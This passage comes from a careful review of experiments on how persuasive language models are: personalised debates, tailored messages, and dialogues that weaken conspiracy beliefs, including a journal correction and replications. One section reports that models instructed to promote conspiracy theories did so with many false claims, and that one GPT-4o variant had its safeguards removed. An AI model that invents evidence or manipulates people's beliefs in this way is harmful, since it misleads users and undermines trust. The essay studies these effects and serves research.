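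| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81.2% increase in odds is smaller than it sounds. If 30% of the people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent, the same increase would bring the figure to about 44%. The paper's other headline number, that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is the same estimate in another form. Odds that are 81.2% higher are 1.812 times as high, and odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

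1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

This probability excludes cases where the two opponents were equally persuasive. The same formula gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 72%.

Both headline numbers compare GPT-4 that had personal data with humans who had none, so they mix the effects of the data and of replacing a person with a model. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The odds were about 49% higher with the data (1.812 divided by 1.219), and the paper reports a P value of 0.04 for that difference. A rough interval calculated from the P value runs from about 2% to 117%, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and only a large estimate could reach significance in a group that small, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 49%.

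The experiment also had no control group of people who did not debate. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Arguing for a position for ten minutes may well strengthen one's belief in it. Part of personalised GPT-4's lead over humans could therefore come from preventing that shift rather than from winning people over.

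The human opponents were at some disadvantage because those with personal data had to read and use it under time pressure, and many were defending a side they disagreed with. Personalised GPT-4 still had a lead over human opponents who happened to believe in their side, though the interval was very wide. Participants recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and adjusting for their guesses reduced the 81.2% only to 70.2%. The researchers found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary arguments. They suspect that it used the data to choose which issues to raise.

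### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparison groups. Hackenburg and Margetts compared targeted GPT-4 with untargeted GPT-4, while the headline result from the debates compares GPT-4 with people. When both experiments are limited to GPT-4 with and without personal data, the debates show a gain in persuasiveness from personal data (P = 0.04, 300 people), while Hackenburg and Margetts found a non-significant loss (nearly 7,000 people).

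The format could explain some of the remaining difference between the results. A model writing a single message has to choose one line of argument before the reader has reacted. In a debate, GPT-4 could combine what it knew about a person with what that person had just written. More demographic detail can't be the explanation, since Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 only six simple facts, fewer than the ten that Teeny and Matz had considered too thin. If Salvi and colleagues' positive result is right, a model does not need a personality profile to benefit from personalisation.

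The effect sizes are hard to compare because one experiment reports points averaged over five questions and the other reports odds on a five-step scale. This difference affects how impressive the results look more than it affects their direction. There is also a serious possibility that the debate result is due to chance, because the lower end of its estimated range is close to zero.

### Tests of tailoring and conversation together

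In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues compared tailoring and conversation in each of two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on controversial topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background and opinions, a six-turn direct argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which it drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. The researchers expected each treatment to work better than the one before it.

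Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message, and most of the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to do best, was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. They calculated that the experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

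One possible reason for the result is that the tailored messages mostly made the same case as the generic ones. When GPT-4o summarised the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, the summaries overlapped heavily across the four treatments. Argyle and colleagues count this as a strength, since it means that the treatments differed in approach and not in the quality of their arguments. But if personalisation works by changing which arguments people hear, as Salvi and colleagues suspect, the tailoring in this experiment was unlikely to have much effect.

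Detecting a gain of less than a point requires a far larger sample, which the British dialogues in the 2025 *Science* paper provided. Hackenburg and colleagues tried personalisation in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt, trained models on dialogues that included such information, and used it in a reward model that chose among draft replies. The last two methods also used nine other facts, such as age, ideology and trust in AI. Across all the experiments, the effect was 8.5 points without personalisation, and personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than 1 point.

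The 0.43-point gain is the most precise estimate available, and it fits most of the earlier results. It is within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts's data allow and is too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected. It fits the lower end of the debate estimate better than the middle. However, even the models without personal data could read and respond to what participants wrote during the conversation. The estimate therefore measures the value of information supplied in advance, not the value of answering a person's actual objections, on which the 2024 conspiracy dialogues relied.

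The *Science* paper contradicts Argyle and colleagues on the effect of conversation, finding that dialogues with GPT-4o were clearly more persuasive than a fixed text. The conversations in its British experiments lasted nine minutes on average, while Argyle and colleagues describe theirs as lasting a few minutes at most. The difference in length may not be the whole explanation, because the two teams also used different models.

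### Models against paid human persuaders

The debates did not settle whether a model without personal data is more persuasive than a human, since GPT-4's 21.9% advantage without it was not significant. Anthropic had also found no significant difference between its best model's written arguments and those of human writers. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave the human persuaders a stronger incentive by offering them a bonus for success. People took an online quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who steered them towards a right or a wrong answer. They followed Claude's suggestions more often than the humans' in both cases, and their scores rose or fell accordingly. But people have much more reason to take a well-informed stranger's advice on a quiz answer they are unsure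 of than on immigration or a presidential candidate.

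## Can a conversation with a model weaken a conspiracy belief?

People who believe a conspiracy theory have usually made up their minds. Many psychologists have argued that such beliefs meet needs that facts can't satisfy, such as the need to feel in control or unusual. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed a simpler reason why earlier corrections had failed. People can believe the same theory because of different evidence, so a standard rebuttal may not address what convinced a particular person. An LLM can respond to whatever evidence that person brings up.

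### The 2024 experiments

The two main experiments followed the same steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence. This was the participant's focal conspiracy.
3. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
4. About 60% of them had three rounds of dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their evidence and rating and instructions to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. The control group talked with it about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system.
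5. Everyone rated the same sentence again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who named no conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50 or said the summary was wrong.

These are the effects as originally published:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect: fall in belief compared with the control group, in points (95% interval) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
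| Fall as a share of starting belief, treated group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall as a share of starting belief, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The widely quoted figure of "about 20%" comes from the second row. It means that the average rating fell by about a fifth of its starting value, not that a fifth of believers gave up their theory. A typical fall would take someone from 80 to 64, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. In Study 1, 27.4% of treated believers ended below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

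The conversations also somewhat reduced belief among people strongly committed to a theory. Among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, though the interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4. For theories about fraud in the 2020 US election, the effect was 10.6 points.

Costello and colleagues contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Belief in the focal conspiracy had barely changed since the end of the conversation, moving an estimated 0.03 points by two months (interval −2.2 to 2.3). Almost a third of participants had dropped out by then, but the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had gone back to their old views. A demand effect is a less likely explanation for answers given two months later, although some people may have remembered their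 last rating and repeated it.

Study 1 also measured belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories, leaving out any that matched the one discussed. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points after the debunking conversations and rose by 1.6 points in the control group, who had chatted about something else. That unexplained rise accounts for about a third of the gap between the groups. Two months later, the treated group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In Study 2, treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but their intention to join a protest in support of it did not fall significantly.

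The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to see whether GPT-4 Turbo had persuaded people with falsehoods. The fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims true and one misleading. The claims came from example conversations on 11 common types of conspiracy theory. The result is reassuring about those conversations, but the sample is too small and selective to give an error rate for the thousands of others.

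### The correction

In 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that a journal is examining a possible problem. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers investigated after learning that others were having trouble reproducing some of the published values. They found that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging files had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

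In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change. *Science* was still evaluating the new analysis then, so this was the researchers' own assessment.

The accepted manuscript's abstract gives 2,190 participants, but the samples in its methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327. The larger sample also appears to include people who rejected the AI's summary, although the researchers reported excluding them.

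In September 2026, the researchers posted a corrected version of their public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It has 748 screened participants in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 had complete ratings from before and after the conversation and were included in the primary analyses, about 7% fewer than the original abstract reported. The revised abstract still gives a reduction of about 20%, but the dataset's public description does not give the effects in points, so all the effects given above, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points, the 27.4% and the follow-up results, are original figures. Their confidence intervals may change too, because the correction calculates standard errors differently from the method described in the manuscript.

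### Tests by other researchers

A fault in one dataset matters less if other teams get the same result with new participants. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no sample sizes or effects, so these experiments are weaker evidence than a published replication would be.

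In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined visitors to a public website where anyone can have a similar conversation. After talking with the model, 61% were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. Dollman calls this a replication, but it uses different data from the original study and is not an experiment, since it had no control group. Also, 68% of the visitors who gave a party leaned Democratic, and some visitors may have been testing the chatbot with theories they did not believe.

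In the most informative independent test, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch and German team had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Belief fell by 7.9 points compared with the control group (interval 5.4 to 10.4), and 12% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint, against fewer than 1% of the controls. The basic finding therefore held up in new data, but the effect was about half that of the original Study 1. It was closer to the 11.8 points that Costello and colleagues had reported for COVID-19 theories, and the two intervals overlap.

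Members of the original team have extended the method to other beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. The conversations reduced their confidence in those claims more than a control dialogue or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. In the post *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. It also improved opinions of Jews among people who had started with an unfavourable view of them.

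### Why the conversations work

A debunking conversation combines evidence, politeness, attention, a machine that may seem impartial, and other things. *Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint by the three original researchers, tested some of these separately in an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the treatment. Belief still fell when participants were told that the AI wanted to change their minds, when the conversation was framed as a debate, and when the model kept its answers concise or supplied information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model was told to persuade without using counterevidence.

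This experiment is good evidence that counterevidence matters, because the researchers controlled whether the model could use it. Their finding that only reasoning-based tactics statistically accounted for belief change is weaker evidence, because they didn't randomly assign how much reasoning each conversation contained. The experiment also doesn't show that facts have to be tailored. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, arguments fitted to a person's values worked about as well as arguments fitted to their information, but both addressed the specific claim the person had made.

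Researchers disagree about whether it matters that the messenger is an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an expert. The label made no significant difference to how much beliefs changed. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims. These changes were measured from before to after the conversation, without a control group. Of the people told they were talking with an expert, 45% wrote comments that clearly referred to a human and 21% suspected an AI.

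Ballot and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a different result. Participants who believed they were debating a person lowered their belief by 13.8 points compared with the control group, nearly twice the effect among those told they were debating a chatbot. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health. The result may also differ because they excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the group told their partner was human, who doubted that claim. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis. If the doubters were also harder to persuade, removing them would inflate the effect of the human label. The excluded people had similar starting beliefs, but that doesn't show how they would have responded to the arguments.

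Neither experiment suggests that people changed their minds because they trusted a machine more than a person. But a model's reputation can reduce its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT defended economists' consensus view against common misconceptions and was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased.

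### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If believers respond to evidence, a model might also persuade people of a conspiracy theory by inventing evidence for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. Because participants started out undecided, both versions of the model faced the same kind of audience.

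The table shows the average change in belief, in points, from before to after the conversation. The researchers left out a neutral control group because beliefs in earlier control groups had barely changed.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
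| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, debunking a conspiracy theory had no consistent advantage over promoting it. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as readily and effectively as the version without safeguards. People also rated GPT-4o as more informative and less adversarial when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. Debunking did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for conversations that promoted the theory.

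Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o kept about 64% of its usual 11.9-point effect, or about 7.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations where GPT-4o failed to promote the theory, but the split seems more even based on their figures. The weaker effect in the other conversations accounts for about 4.3 points of the reduction, and the failures account for the remaining 3 or so.

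An accuracy rule therefore only reduces the problem. A model can still mislead people by presenting suggestive facts without the context that explains them, and fact-checking individual claims would not catch this.

GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points in that condition. The other models mostly complied, but the share of their claims that were false varied widely. Of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made when promoting a theory, 41% were false, compared with 89% for Gemini 3 Pro, yet Claude raised belief by more. In Anthropic's earlier test, a prompt that allowed invented facts was more persuasive, but across these models a higher share of false claims did not go with more persuasion.

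Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, people learned in a second conversation that the model had misled them, and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came right after the deception, from researchers who knew which claims were false. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get such a correction.

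In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts about their theory. After conversations that debunked the theory, the share who would probably post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations that promoted it raised that share by at most about 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more cautious about what they say in public than about what they privately consider likely, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

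### Theories about recent events

A model arguing about the moon landing can draw on decades of published evidence, but it has much less to use in the week after an assassination attempt. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within two weeks of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Their analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial views of the event. Some debated those views with Google's Gemini, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest had an unrelated chat.

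The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively. These effects are smaller than the 2024 ones, but the samples included people who were close to undecided, so their belief had less room to fall.

The Trump comparison has a weakness, because 32 people quit during the debunking conversation and only three quit the other two conditions combined. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the debunking conversation still does better than an unrelated chat, but it might not do better than the fact list.

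With so little known about Trump's attacker, Gemini relied less on facts and more on questions, credible sources and arguments for waiting. Pointing out that nobody yet has good evidence for a plot may therefore also weaken belief in one, which complicates the conclusion that counterevidence accounts for the whole effect. The researchers did not vary these strategies, so they can't say which helped. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini wrongly denied that Kirk had been killed, but leaving those conversations out barely changed the immediate results.

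The evidence that people became more sceptical of later conspiracy theories is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, treated participants had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the treatment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. Treated participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

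### Conversation, information and accuracy in politics

The conversation's advantage over a list of facts could come from the exchange itself or from the model presenting more material. The same uncertainty affects the 2025 *Science* experiments on British political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but the conversations also had room for far more arguments.

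The political effects faded more than the conspiracy effects. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month, while Costello and colleagues detected no decline over two months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing both sides of a current political issue but seldom hear new arguments about an old conspiracy theory.

Information seemed to matter in both settings. In the *Science* experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the result of removing counterevidence in *Just the facts*.

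The models' claims were less reliable than the 2024 fact-check might suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check more than 466,000 claims, which scored an average of 77 out of 100 for accuracy. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56%. Accuracy may have fallen because models that have to supply many facts run out of accurate ones.

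The contrast with the conspiracy experiments is probably due in part to which side the model had to defend. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, 4.5% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it argued against a conspiracy theory, and 22.8% were false when it argued for one. On political issues, a model may have to defend a position that has much less evidence than the case against a conspiracy theory usually does.
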